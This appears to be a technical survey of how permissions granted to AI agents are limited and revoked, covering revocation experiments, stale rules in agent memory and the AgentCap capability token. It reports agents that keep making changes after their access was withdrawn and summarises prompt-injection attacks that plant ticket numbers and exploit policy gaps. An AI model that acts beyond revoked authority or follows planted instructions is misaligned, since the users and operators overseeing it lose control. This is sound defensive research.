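All ten runs of each strategy gave identical results because the agent's speed never varied. The close match with the formulas therefore shows that the program follows them, but does not show how real agents would behave. For the periodic check, the match also depends on a network delay of one tick, although the scenario lists five. With five ticks, the limit would be 2,800 calls, and the simulated agent stayed under that too.

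In CapLease, a user who approves one refund sets a budget of one, and renewals don't add to it. By contrast, an agent in Parakhin's scheme can renew its execution count of 50 calls as often as it likes until someone revokes the permission. If it has used $k$ of those calls when that happens, it can make at most $50 - k$ more, however fast it runs, because the authority will refuse the next renewal.

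The execution count's advantage over expiry, 50 unauthorized calls against 6,000, is less impressive than it looks because, at a constant speed, it comes entirely from checking more often. At 100 calls per tick, an agent limited to 50 calls checks in every half tick, or 120 times while the 60-tick token runs without a check. Unauthorized calls fall by the same factor of 120. A token that expired after half a tick would also have allowed 50 calls.

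The execution count helps if the agent speeds up. At 1,000 calls per tick, the half-tick token would allow 500 calls, while the count would still allow only 50. But with only a count, a slow agent making one call an hour could keep using a revoked permission for two days. Developers can avoid both problems by setting an expiry as well as a count.

Another of Parakhin's simulations removes the difference in checking. Ten agents in a bank each acted in about half the ticks, so a budget of 60 calls lasted around 120 ticks, as long as the tokens it was compared with. On average, the execution count allowed 32.3 unauthorized calls, expiry allowed 29.9, and immediate notice allowed 14.9.

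He also reports a 184-fold reduction in calls, from 2,951 to 16, for agents whose suspicious behavior triggered an automatic revocation. But in that simulation the tokens lasted 3,000 ticks and the run ended after 300, so no token could expire. A periodic check allowed about 11 calls, fewer than the execution count did.

Parakhin puts the overhead of a 50-call limit at 2%, the share of calls that trigger a check. The share of time spent waiting for checks could be much higher. His calculation assumes a check takes one tick, so an agent that used its 50 calls in half a tick and then waited a full tick for permission to continue would spend two-thirds of its time waiting.

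Limiting the number of calls also doesn't limit the harm each call can do, as Parakhin acknowledges. Fifty calls might read fifty customer records, or one of them might delete a production database. The refund on ticket 42 takes only one call, so the limit would have to be one, which means a check before every call, as with Richer's query.

### Six stages of a revocation

These calculations assume that the notice arrives and takes effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, asked what evidence would justify telling the user that her revocation is complete. They consider a system in which several tool gateways each store a copy of an agent's permission. A receiver accepts security events from the authorization server and forwards them to the gateways assigned to it. They divide the path of a revocation into six stages:

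| Stage | What has happened | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The authorization server marks the approval as withdrawn |
| C1 | The transmitter has stored a signed event in its queue | The event is waiting to go out |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the event | The transmitter gets a success code |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the event | The event would survive a restart |
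| C4 | Every assigned gateway has stored the refusal and sent a receipt | Each gateway is set to refuse the refund |
| C5 | No prohibited effect has come through any of these gateways during a set period | The payment service has paid nothing |

Let $e$ be the revoked permission, $G(e)$ the set of gateways that might accept it, and $W$ the period of observation. A revocation is complete if

$$C_0(e) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{g \in G(e)} \big( C_4(g,e) \land C_5(g,e,W) \big)$$

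In words, the issuer has recorded the revocation, every gateway has confirmed it, and no prohibited action has gone through any gateway. C1 to C3 don't appear because they record only progress.

Liu and colleagues prove that the records up to C3 can't establish completion. Two runs can have identical records up to that point but end differently. In one, the receiver forwards the event and every gateway refuses. In the other, the connection to one gateway fails, and that gateway lets a refund through. Somebody who sees only the records up to C3 has to give the same answer for both runs, and the answer "complete" would be wrong for the second.

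The definition covers only the listed gateways, the observed calls and the chosen period. If an operator forgets to list a gateway, that gateway can keep paying refunds even though the revocation counts as complete.

According to Liu and colleagues, the IETF draft *Global Token Revocation* (2026) makes a related distinction between accepting a revocation request and completing it, and lets the server send a notice on completion. But a request counts as complete once the issuer has revoked the tokens and requires a new login, without any confirmation from the gateways.

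### The experiment on sixteen machines

Liu and colleagues then built a system in which they could stop a revocation between C3 and C4. It ran on 16 rented machines in one AWS region, eight of which were gateways. The other eight ran Keycloak (an open-source identity server), Keycloak's database on a separate machine, two receivers, a file service, a database service, a program that sent the agent's calls, and a program that caused the fault.

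They prepared 225 calls, 112 that created a file and 113 that added a row to a database. The calls took their identities from MCPMark, a public benchmark for agents that use MCP, but each now made a simple, easily counted change. Receiver A was responsible for four gateways, which handled 113 of the calls, and Receiver B for the other four, which handled 112.

Each test went as follows:

1. Keycloak creates a login session, then ends it and sends a signed `session-revoked` event to both receivers.
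2. Both receivers reply with HTTP status code 202 ("Accepted") and store the event.
3. In the normal case, both receivers forward the revocation to their gateways. In the fault case, a firewall rule on receiver B blocks only its messages to its own gateways.
4. The test program sends all 225 calls.
5. Liu and colleagues count new files and rows directly at the two services, without relying on the gateways' replies.

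After each fault, they removed the firewall rule, waited for receiver B's gateways to confirm the revocation and sent the calls again. They ran 30 blocks, each with a normal, a fault and a recovery phase, and put the normal phase first in half of them. They then repeated everything on 16 newly set-up machines. Each of the two executions gave the same totals:

| Phase | Receiver B's reply to Keycloak | Gateways that confirmed to B | Calls allowed | Files and rows created |
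|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 202 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6,750 | 0 |
| Fault | 202 | 0 of 4 | 3,360 of 6,750 | 3,360 |
| Recovery | Earlier reply stands | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6,750 | 0 |

In every fault phase, 112 of the 225 calls went through, or 49.78%. The design fixed this number in advance, because it is the number of calls assigned to receiver B's gateways. If B had been responsible for two gateways, the figure would have been about 25%. The 60 identical blocks are also not 60 independent observations. The experiment measures what happens once this connection has failed, and Liu and colleagues state that it doesn't estimate how often such failures happen in practice.

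The delivery record did not show that the gateway was still accepting an old permission. This finding is more useful than the gateway's behavior, which is unsurprising. In a smaller test with the same kind of failure, Keycloak correctly recorded the event as delivered, but an administrator who checked that record would have wrongly concluded that the agent had lost its access.

Polling alone didn't solve this. In another test, receiver B polled Keycloak for events instead of waiting for Keycloak to push them. Polling delivered the event, but B's gateway allowed calls until the event had arrived and taken effect. Polling also can't recover an event that Keycloak has already pushed successfully, because Keycloak no longer lists it as waiting.

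The researchers themselves built the receivers, the gateways and the code that matched a Keycloak session to an agent's permission, and Keycloak's support for SSF is still experimental. To check that the result didn't depend on their gateways, they repeated the test on a single machine with Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for evaluating access rules. When they blocked updates for file operations, all 112 file calls succeeded and all 113 database calls failed.

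### A live agent after its permission was revoked

The 225 calls were fixed in advance, but a real agent might notice a problem and stop. Liu and colleagues therefore ran MCPMark's own agent, unmodified, with the model GPT-4.1 mini on ten file and database tasks. As soon as the agent's first call finished, but before it saw the result, they ended the Keycloak session and waited until both receivers had verified the event. The agent then chose its next steps freely.

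| | Revocation reached the gateways | Revocation stopped at the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with further calls | 17 | 18 |
| Further calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The agent made fewer than two calls on average before giving up when the gateways refused, and about nineteen when they didn't. The two columns therefore don't compare the same calls, and comparing 344 with 31 doesn't measure how much the fault increased the danger. Of the 20 runs with the fault, 16 led to changes. In two others the agent's calls changed nothing, and in the remaining two it made no further calls.

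The agent was also weak, completing only 4 of the experiment's 60 task-runs, 20 of which had no revocation. A more capable agent might have made fewer calls and more of the requested changes. Nobody had told the agent that its permission was gone, so the test shows only that it didn't happen to stop, not that it would have ignored a warning.

### Receipts and repairs

To check whether a revocation worked, an operator needs receipts from the gateways. Liu and colleagues wrote a monitor that collects these receipts, the gateways' decisions and the effects seen at the services. It gives one of four verdicts: complete, partly enforced, not enough evidence, or violated. If a gateway allows a refund at 10:06 and confirms the revocation at 10:07, the verdict remains "violated".

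The researchers tested the monitor on eight situations, only one of which was a complete revocation. Treating C3 as completion gave the wrong answer for the other seven. Treating C4 as completion gave the wrong answer for five, including one in which a gateway had confirmed the revocation but an effect had still occurred. The monitor got all eight right. Since the researchers designed both the monitor and the situations, this confirms that the monitor follows its definition of complete revocation, but not that the definition covers every failure.

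The monitor depends on the issuer's and transmitter's records being accurate. It was also slow to store evidence, taking 3.8 seconds to record receipts from 1,024 gateways because the program wrote them to disk one at a time.

While receipts are missing, an orchestrator (the software that assigns work to agents) can hold back new refunds, check them directly with the authorization server, or stop the affected task. A gateway that is cut off completely can't receive updates, so it will refuse the refund only if its stored permission expires or if it is set to refuse whenever it lacks a recent confirmation. But then it will also refuse legitimate refunds during an outage.

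### Two hypotheses that failed

Liu and colleagues also expected that a combination of methods would limit the problem at a reasonable cost. In this design, the issuer pushes each revocation, gateways pass missed ones to each other, and a readable log serves as a backup. They compared ten methods in a model with 1,000 gateways, with limits set in advance on messages, lost service and other costs. These are some of the results when an operator withheld revocations from 20% of the gateways:

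| Method | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Push with repair | 0.9 unauthorized calls and 8.0 messages per gateway; within the limits |
| Reading a signed log every 10 seconds | 50.5 unauthorized calls and 6.0 messages per gateway; within the limits |
| Pushed events alone, as in CAEP | Only 80% completeness for revocation notices |
| Regular heartbeats, with access ending when they stop | 12 messages per gateway, over the limit |
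| Query on every request, refusing if there is no reply | 600 messages per gateway and a 20% loss of legitimate service |
| 60-second expiry | No revocation notice and no evidence for an audit |

Push with repair clearly did best on unauthorized calls. But when the operator withheld revocations from half the gateways, it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, so it failed under the study's own limit of 8.1. Reading the log still needed only 6.0. How much this failure matters depends on the limit, since an operator who can handle ten messages per gateway would still choose repair, with 1.7 unauthorized calls per gateway against 50.5. These results come from models of how each method behaves, so a real product could do better or worse.

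The other hypothesis was that concentrating effort according to risk would reduce harm by at least 30% compared with treating everything equally. An earlier model had suggested that such a schedule would reduce harm. In a test on records of 204 MCPMark task-runs, the schedule missed the target on both measures. Its average result on each was slightly worse than with equal treatment, but the uncertainty was large enough that the schedule may make no difference. Liu and colleagues reported both failures and left the limits unchanged.

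### Revoked facts in an agent's memory

Even a revocation that reaches every gateway doesn't remove what the agent has already read. Many agents save facts from earlier work in a memory system, which finds the ones most relevant to a new question and adds them to the model's input. Suppose the shop once let agents make refunds without a manager's approval but has since withdrawn that rule. If the memory system returns the old rule, the agent may still follow it.

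Some memory systems keep a withdrawn fact for the historical record and mark it as invalid. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether the mark affects what agents receive. They used five systems: Graphiti, Zep (which uses Graphiti's engine), mem0, langmem and cognee.

The researchers wrote nine scenarios, each with an old rule or instruction that permitted a harmful action and a new one that prohibited it. In one, the old rule let a single reviewer approve new software for release. They stored both rules and asked an ordinary question, such as whether to approve a release. The memory system returned its best matches, and a model chose between a safe and an unsafe action. Each of nine models did this ten times per scenario, for a total of 810 trials per setup.

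In the main test, the researchers wrote the facts into each system in its own format, already marked where the system allowed this. Zep didn't allow it, so this test covered only four systems:

| System | What it did with the old rule | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned it | 358 of 810 (44.2%) |
| mem0, with its filter switched off | Returned it | 341 of 810 (42.1%) |
| mem0, default settings | Withheld it | 0 of 810 |
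| langmem and cognee | Had deleted it | 0 of 810 each |

In this test, mem0 enforced revocation by default, although Shen and colleagues write in their abstract that no system does. It returned expired facts only after the researchers changed a setting. Graphiti and the altered mem0 also produced no unsafe actions in 1,620 trials when a filter excluded marked facts.

Without a filter, the models received the text of both rules but not the dates or the marks, so they had little evidence of which rule was current. The old rule always came first. A memory system ranks facts by how closely they match the question, and Shen and colleagues think their old rules ranked higher because the wording was more absolute. They wrote those rules themselves, so real policies might rank differently.

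Rates for individual models ranged from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the more powerful models had no clear advantage. Telling the models to disregard outdated facts reduced the overall rate only from 43.1% to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which fact was outdated.

A rule in the model's instructions seemed to help more. Agents acted unsafely in 12.9% of trials where the instructions prohibited the action and in 81.0% where they didn't. But the two sets of trials covered different scenarios, and a model might refuse some of the prohibited actions, such as deleting audit logs, even without a rule.

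### When nobody marked the old rule

In a second test, the researchers gave each system ordinary text describing the change and left it to infer that the old rule no longer applied. This is closer to how an agent would learn about a new policy. Graphiti marked the old rule as outdated in four of nine scenarios and Zep in six. mem0, langmem and cognee never marked it and kept both rules, so mem0's default filter had nothing to exclude. Applications couldn't use Zep's marks, because Zep doesn't include them in its replies.

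The results varied much more here. Agents acted unsafely in 364 of 810 trials with Zep, but in only 81 with Graphiti and 44 with cognee, so the high rates in the main test shouldn't be read as typical of agents with memory.

For cases without a usable mark, Shen and colleagues propose a guard, a program between the agent and its memory that works in two steps:

1. It withholds any fact that the memory system has marked as revoked.
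2. Among the rest, it looks for pairs that cover the same subject but contradict each other, for example because they give different amounts. If it can tell which is older, it withholds that one. Otherwise it keeps both and reports the conflict.

An earlier version assumed that whichever fact appeared first in the results was newer. On a system without dates, it withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, and the rate of unsafe actions rose from zero to 100%.

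Where marks were available, the guard matched the filter because both read the same field. In the second test, the guard eliminated unsafe actions with mem0, where the filter had left 5 under one setting and 24 under the other. With Zep, it reduced them only from 364 to 315. With cognee and Graphiti, agents did slightly worse with the guard than without it, because it sometimes withheld facts that were still valid. With the altered mem0, it withheld 6 of 24 current facts.

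### A revoked rule that survives in the agent's notes

A filter also fails if the agent records a decision that relied on an outdated rule. Suppose the support agent makes a refund under the old rule and notes that refunds don't need a manager's approval. The memory system treats the note as current because it is new.

Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti, using runs in which the first agent had already acted unsafely. When they stored its decision directly as a record, the next agent acted unsafely in 71.6% of runs even with the filter on, and the rate rose to 83.1% two agents later. When they passed the decision through Graphiti's usual process for adding text, Graphiti kept only 43 of 358 notes and marked about half of those as outdated, and the rate for the next agent was 7.5%. An application that stores every decision directly is therefore at much greater risk than one that uses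 Graphiti's usual process.

Asking another agent for a second opinion helped very little. In a further test, a reviewing agent searched the same memory with its own question, without seeing the first agent's proposal. The reviewer repeated the first agent's unsafe choice in 341 of 354 runs. Without the first agent's note in the memory, it still chose the unsafe action in 294 of 360 runs, because its search also retrieved the old rule. When the filter was applied to every agent's searches, no agent acted unsafely.

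These agents relied only on their memory to determine which rule applied. If the payment service required a manager's approval for each refund, it would reject an unapproved call regardless of what the agent remembered. That protection isn't available when the agent gives the approval itself, such as when it decides whether new software may be released.

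## AgentCap: a signed capability token for tool calls

A signed token can state the limits of a permission, so a payment service can verify them without contacting the issuer. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao at Virginia Tech designed AgentCap, which applies this idea to individual tool calls. It builds on an older kind of token, the macaroon, whose holder can add restrictions without asking anyone.

### Adding a restriction to a token

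An agent can't edit an ordinary signed token. To delegate part of its authority, it must either hand over the whole token or request a narrower one. *CAPMAS* (2026), a delegation design for groups of agents, cites OAuth Token Exchange as the standard way to request a narrower token.

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, let the holder do the narrowing. They use HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a text into a short code. Nobody can compute the right code without the key, and the code doesn't reveal the key. Suppose the support agent may refund any ticket and wants a second agent to refund only ticket 42:

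1. The payment service picks a random identifier $n$ and uses its secret root key $K$ to compute $s_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, n)$. The support agent receives $n$ and $s_0$.
2. The support agent's software adds the restriction "ticket = 42" and uses the old code as the key for a new one, $s_1 = \text{HMAC}(s_0, \text{"ticket = 42"})$.
3. It gives the second agent $n$, the restriction and $s_1$, but keeps $s_0$.
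4. When the second agent requests a refund, the payment service recomputes both codes from $K$, compares the result with $s_1$, and checks that the request is for ticket 42.

To remove the restriction, the second agent would need $s_0$, which it can't work out from $s_1$. It can add another restriction in the same way, such as a lower amount. But the support agent still has the unrestricted macaroon, so a planted message could lead it to refund ticket 99.

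Birgisson and colleagues call these restrictions caveats. A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that the user's approval is still valid. This makes revocation possible, but someone has to contact that service before the refund.

A service needs $K$ to verify a macaroon, and anyone with $K$ can create one with any permissions they like. The hosting company behind Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) didn't want to give that key to each of its internal services. Its token, Biscuit, uses public-key signatures, so a service can verify a token without being able to create one. Docs.rs' *Crate biscuit_auth*, the documentation for Biscuit's Rust library, describes a token as a chain of signed blocks. To restrict a token to ticket 42, the holder would add a block with this check:

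`check if resource("ticket/42"), operation("refund");`

In the Biscuit documentation's example, adding a similar check for one file increases the token from 249 to 385 bytes. The documentation excludes revocation from Biscuit's goals because revocation requires records outside the token.

### What an AgentCap token contains

An operator who uses AgentCap writes a policy in advance. Whenever the model proposes a tool call, a wrapper around the tools requests a token from AgentCap's policy engine. A gateway then checks the token before it forwards the call. The sample policy that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao give for a bank allows one write to `bank_account/transfers` within 30 seconds. A refund token modeled on it could look like this:

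| Field | Value for the refund on ticket 42 |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | `cap-17` |
| Agent | The support agent |
| Action | Write |
| Resource | `shop/refunds` |
| Declared intent | `settle_complaint` |
| Session | This afternoon's session |
| Trust score when issued | 0.8 |
| Issued | 10:00:50 |
| Expires | 10:01:20 |
| Call budget | 1 |
| Prerequisites | Permission to read tickets |
| Exclusion groups | `financial_write`, which the policy may forbid in combination with other groups |
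| Audit reference | The log entry for this decision |

The intent field only prevents the agent from using a token issued for one declared intent under a different one. It doesn't prove what the agent is trying to do, because the model declares the intent itself.

The policy engine issues a token if seven conditions hold. The tool must be in the policy, the policy must permit the declared intent, and the agent must hold the prerequisites in the same session. The agent's trust score must be high enough, and AgentCap must not have sandboxed the agent (withdrawn all its permissions). The new token must not create a forbidden combination, and sensitive arguments must have an acceptable source. For example, the engine refuses a token for a refund on ticket 99 if the policy treats customers' messages as untrusted and the number 99 appears only in such a message.

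### What the gateway must look up

The gateway can verify offline that the policy engine issued these claims and that nobody has changed them, but it needs other information for the remaining checks:

| Check before the call | What the gateway needs besides the signed token |
|---|---|
| The token has not expired | A clock |
| The action and resource match | The call itself |
| The right agent is presenting the token | Evidence of the caller's identity |
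| Nobody has revoked the token | A current record of revocations |
| The budget is not used up | A current count of calls |

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't explain how the gateway establishes the caller's identity. If callers simply state their names, a thief who has copied the token can state the right one.

### Ticket 42 again

If the agent presents the same token at 10:02, the gateway refuses it because its single call is used up and it has expired. But the published design doesn't prevent semantic replay. If the reply to the first refund gets lost and the model proposes the refund again, the wrapper requests a new token. None of the seven conditions counts earlier refunds, so the engine can issue a second token with a budget of one, and the customer receives another $500.

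The resource mismatch is harder to judge. The token has no field for the call's arguments, and `shop/refunds` covers both tickets. Each grant in AgentCap's policy language has a fixed resource, so naming the ticket there would require a separate grant for every ticket. Otherwise, protection depends on the source of the ticket number. This works against a number planted in a customer's message, but not if the user writes, "Refund ticket 42, and check whether the goods for ticket 99 have arrived," because both numbers then come from a trusted source. The token in *Insuring Every Action* includes a fingerprint of the exact action, which would differ for ticket 99.

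When the user withdraws her approval at 10:05, any token from 10:01 has already expired, but the agent could request a new one at 10:06. AgentCap's policy language can revoke permissions when an agent's trust score falls, but it has no rule for a user who changes her mind. The operator would have to connect her withdrawal to the policy engine. AgentCap could also fail to detect a changed fact, such as the return of the wrong goods, because the prerequisite covers only permission to read the ticket, not its current contents. The token in *Insuring Every Action* includes a fingerprint of the data behind the decision, and the executor rejects the token for that action if the data has changed.

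### Three children with the parent's budget

An agent can delegate an AgentCap token within its session if the policy allows delegation between the two types of agent. Let $a$ be the action, $r$ the resource, $b$ the budget, $e$ the expiry and $d$ the number of further delegations allowed. The child's token, marked with primes, must satisfy:

$$a' = a, \quad r' = r, \quad b' \le b, \quad e' \le e, \quad d' < d$$

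When an agent delegates to a child agent, it signs the child's token. The gateway follows the chain back to the token that the policy engine issued, checking each token's signature, limits and revocation status. Revoking the parent's token therefore disables the child's too.

Suppose a supervisor agent has a budget of 10 refunds and gives each of three workers a token with a budget of 10. Each worker's token is valid because its budget does not exceed the supervisor's. If the gateway counts each token separately, the four agents can make $10 + 3 \times 10 = 40$ refunds. At $500 each, that is $20,000 instead of $5,000.

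Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't describe the gateway subtracting a child's calls from the parent's budget. The gateway compares the child's limits with a snapshot of the parent's limits at delegation, so this check can't include later calls. A developer could add a shared count, but the published rules don't require one. The total grows quickly with further delegation. If every agent delegates to three others and the chain is three steps long, $1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40$ agents hold tokens and can together make 400 refunds.

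Other designs limit the total:

| Rule | Supervisor | Three workers | Most refunds possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each child's budget is at most the parent's, with separate counts | 10 | 10 each | 40 |
| The parent gives up what the child receives | 1 | 3 each | 10 |
| All four share one count | 10 in common | The same 10 | 10 |

*Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, uses the second rule. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a supervisor with a budget of 10 could give a worker −5 and end up with 15. The developers fixed this in the next version. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol, reserves the child's limit from the parent's budget and also debits the parent for everything the child spends.

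Splitting a budget becomes difficult when a worker stops responding. The supervisor could take back the worker's three refunds, but the worker may already have sent a request that hasn't gone through yet. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) warns that limits between supervisor and worker don't by themselves prevent overspending in such cases. It represents the budget as credits that only one agent can hold at a time, and its gateway verifies a signed permit before accepting a call for the first time.

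A shared count avoids having to divide the budget. In *FactGate* (2026), a gateway that limits how much data agents can read, a task and all its delegated parts use one ledger. If the task and one of its parts request the same fact, the ledger counts it once. But a second top-level task for the same user gets its own ledger, so somebody still has to decide which tasks belong together.

### A folder cannot become a file

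AgentCap's rule $r' = r$ also prevents a supervisor from delegating access to only part of a resource, which would often be useful. For example, a supervisor with a token for `shop/refunds` can't create a token for ticket 42 alone. It must delegate access to all refunds or have the policy engine issue a separate token under a narrower grant. The action must also stay the same, so an agent that may read and write can't delegate reading alone.

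Biscuit and macaroons allow both. In an example from *CAPMAS*, an orchestrator restricts a macaroon to the "Projects" domain before passing it to a manager agent. The manager then restricts it to read access and passes it to a database agent. Neither the orchestrator nor the manager contacts the issuer to do this.

AgentCap's stricter rule is easier to check because the gateway only has to compare two names. To allow narrower resources, it would need to determine whether one resource lies inside another. Checking only that a path starts with `tickets/` would accept `tickets/../payroll`, which many systems interpret as a path outside the folder.

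### How well AgentCap blocked attacks

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao evaluated AgentCap on two public benchmarks built by other researchers. They used 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked versions from AgentDojo. They also used 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent, some meant to cause direct harm and others to steal data. They ran each setting once with GPT-4o and once with GPT-5.4.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
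|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

AgentCap blocked many attacks. When there was no attack, it reduced task completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points because it sometimes refused tool calls the user's task needed.

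The policies had gaps, despite the zeros for GPT-5.4. Some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the policy left an argument unprotected or didn't label an untrusted field. Others only needed the model to write a particular answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies before the tests and didn't change them afterwards, so GPT-5.4 apparently ran with the same gaps but didn't fall for the attacks that used them. An attacker who knew the policy could target those gaps.

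The policies were also unusually well matched to the tasks. The researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies after reading the descriptions of the users' tasks, and for InjecAgent they used the benchmark's list of which tool each task legitimately needs. An operator rarely knows this much about future requests. With GPT-4o, AgentCap completed 74.88% of the users' tasks under attack and Progent completed 59.64%, but part of that difference may come from who wrote the policies, since the model generated Progent's during the run.

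Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built the remaining tests themselves. In five scenarios, AgentCap blocked three malicious calls, two forbidden combinations of permissions, and nine attempts to expand delegated authority or use it in another session. Another 593 software tests covered functions including issuing, delegating and revoking tokens. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report no test of a refund repeated after a lost reply, or of several children whose budgets add up to more than the parent's.

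Issuing a token took a median of 66.9 microseconds, verifying one took 79.9, and handling a three-level delegation chain took 151.4. The revocation records were probably on the same machine, because these times are so short. A gateway that had to look up a record elsewhere would take longer.

The trust score could cause more trouble than the delay. By default an agent starts at 0.8, and each refused call multiplies its score by 0.7. After one refusal the score is 0.56, but the sample banking policy requires 0.8 to send money. Each normal outcome raises the score by only 1% of its remaining distance to 1, so the agent would need 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8. An attacker whose planted instruction causes one refused call could therefore block legitimate payments for some time.

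### Tokens tied to an agent's identity

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, a September 2026 proposal by Subramanian and Sengupta of Accenture Labs, addresses agents and services that belong to different organizations. Each token names the agent that may use it. As with DPoP, a service can require the sender to prove that it holds the agent's private key, here by signing a random text. The key stays in a separate module that the model can't read.

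In their example, a user gives an agent called Atlas $5,000 to plan a holiday in Paris. Atlas gives a flight agent called Skyway a limit of $1,500 and delegates hotels, restaurants and local transport to others. The agents first reserve everything. If the user agrees to the plan, Atlas revokes the agents' tokens and issues new ones that allow them to pay. The user can stop everything by revoking Atlas's permission, provided the airline and the hotel check the whole chain.

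Subramanian and Sengupta consider revocation extremely hard or even impossible if services check tokens entirely offline. They prefer an online service that confirms whether a token is still valid, and accept the extra delay in most cases. One alternative they give is to issue tokens that expire after about five minutes and make agents renew them, but a revoked token can then remain usable until it expires.

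The online check suits payments better, since a single late call can move all the money, while short lifetimes may be enough for reading restaurant menus. But the online check brings back some of the central control that the proposal was meant to avoid, because a hotel can't confirm a token while the validation service is down. Looking up each parent in the chain is another option, but it takes longer as the chain grows.

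The proposal includes no measurements, and its spending limits raise the same question as AgentCap's budgets. If Atlas gives two agents limits of $5,000 each, neither limit exceeds Atlas's own. The airline and the hotel each see only one payment, so neither can tell that the total is $10,000 unless they share a record.

### Tokens or a central policy service

Capability tokens are most useful when agents and services have no common administrator. An agent can restrict a Biscuit to ticket 42 and give it to a contractor's agent, and any service with the issuer's public key can enforce the restriction. The contractor needs no account with the issuer, and the issuer doesn't have to be online. The restriction stays with the token if the contractor's agent passes it on. Using these tokens adds little time. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a design that uses Biscuit for delegation chains, and reports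 that its overhead in one deployment was 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time.

The case for a central policy service is that the payment service already needs to check a live record of withdrawals and earlier refunds before each refund, and that record can hold the other limits too. Only a shared record can show that three workers have together used up their supervisor's budget. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes this arrangement, in which the infrastructure stores each agent's scope, budget and earlier actions and checks them before every action. The CapLease experiments also found that a server ledger alone prevented replay just as well as a ledger combined with a signed manifest. However, a central service must be available for every call, and an attacker who takes it over can approve anything.

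For refunds within one company, the argument for the central service is stronger. AgentCap already depends on such a service, since the wrapper contacts the policy engine before each call and the gateway checks current revocations and budgets. Its signed tokens would be more useful if another company ran the gateway, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave secure delegation between separately run agents and servers to future work.
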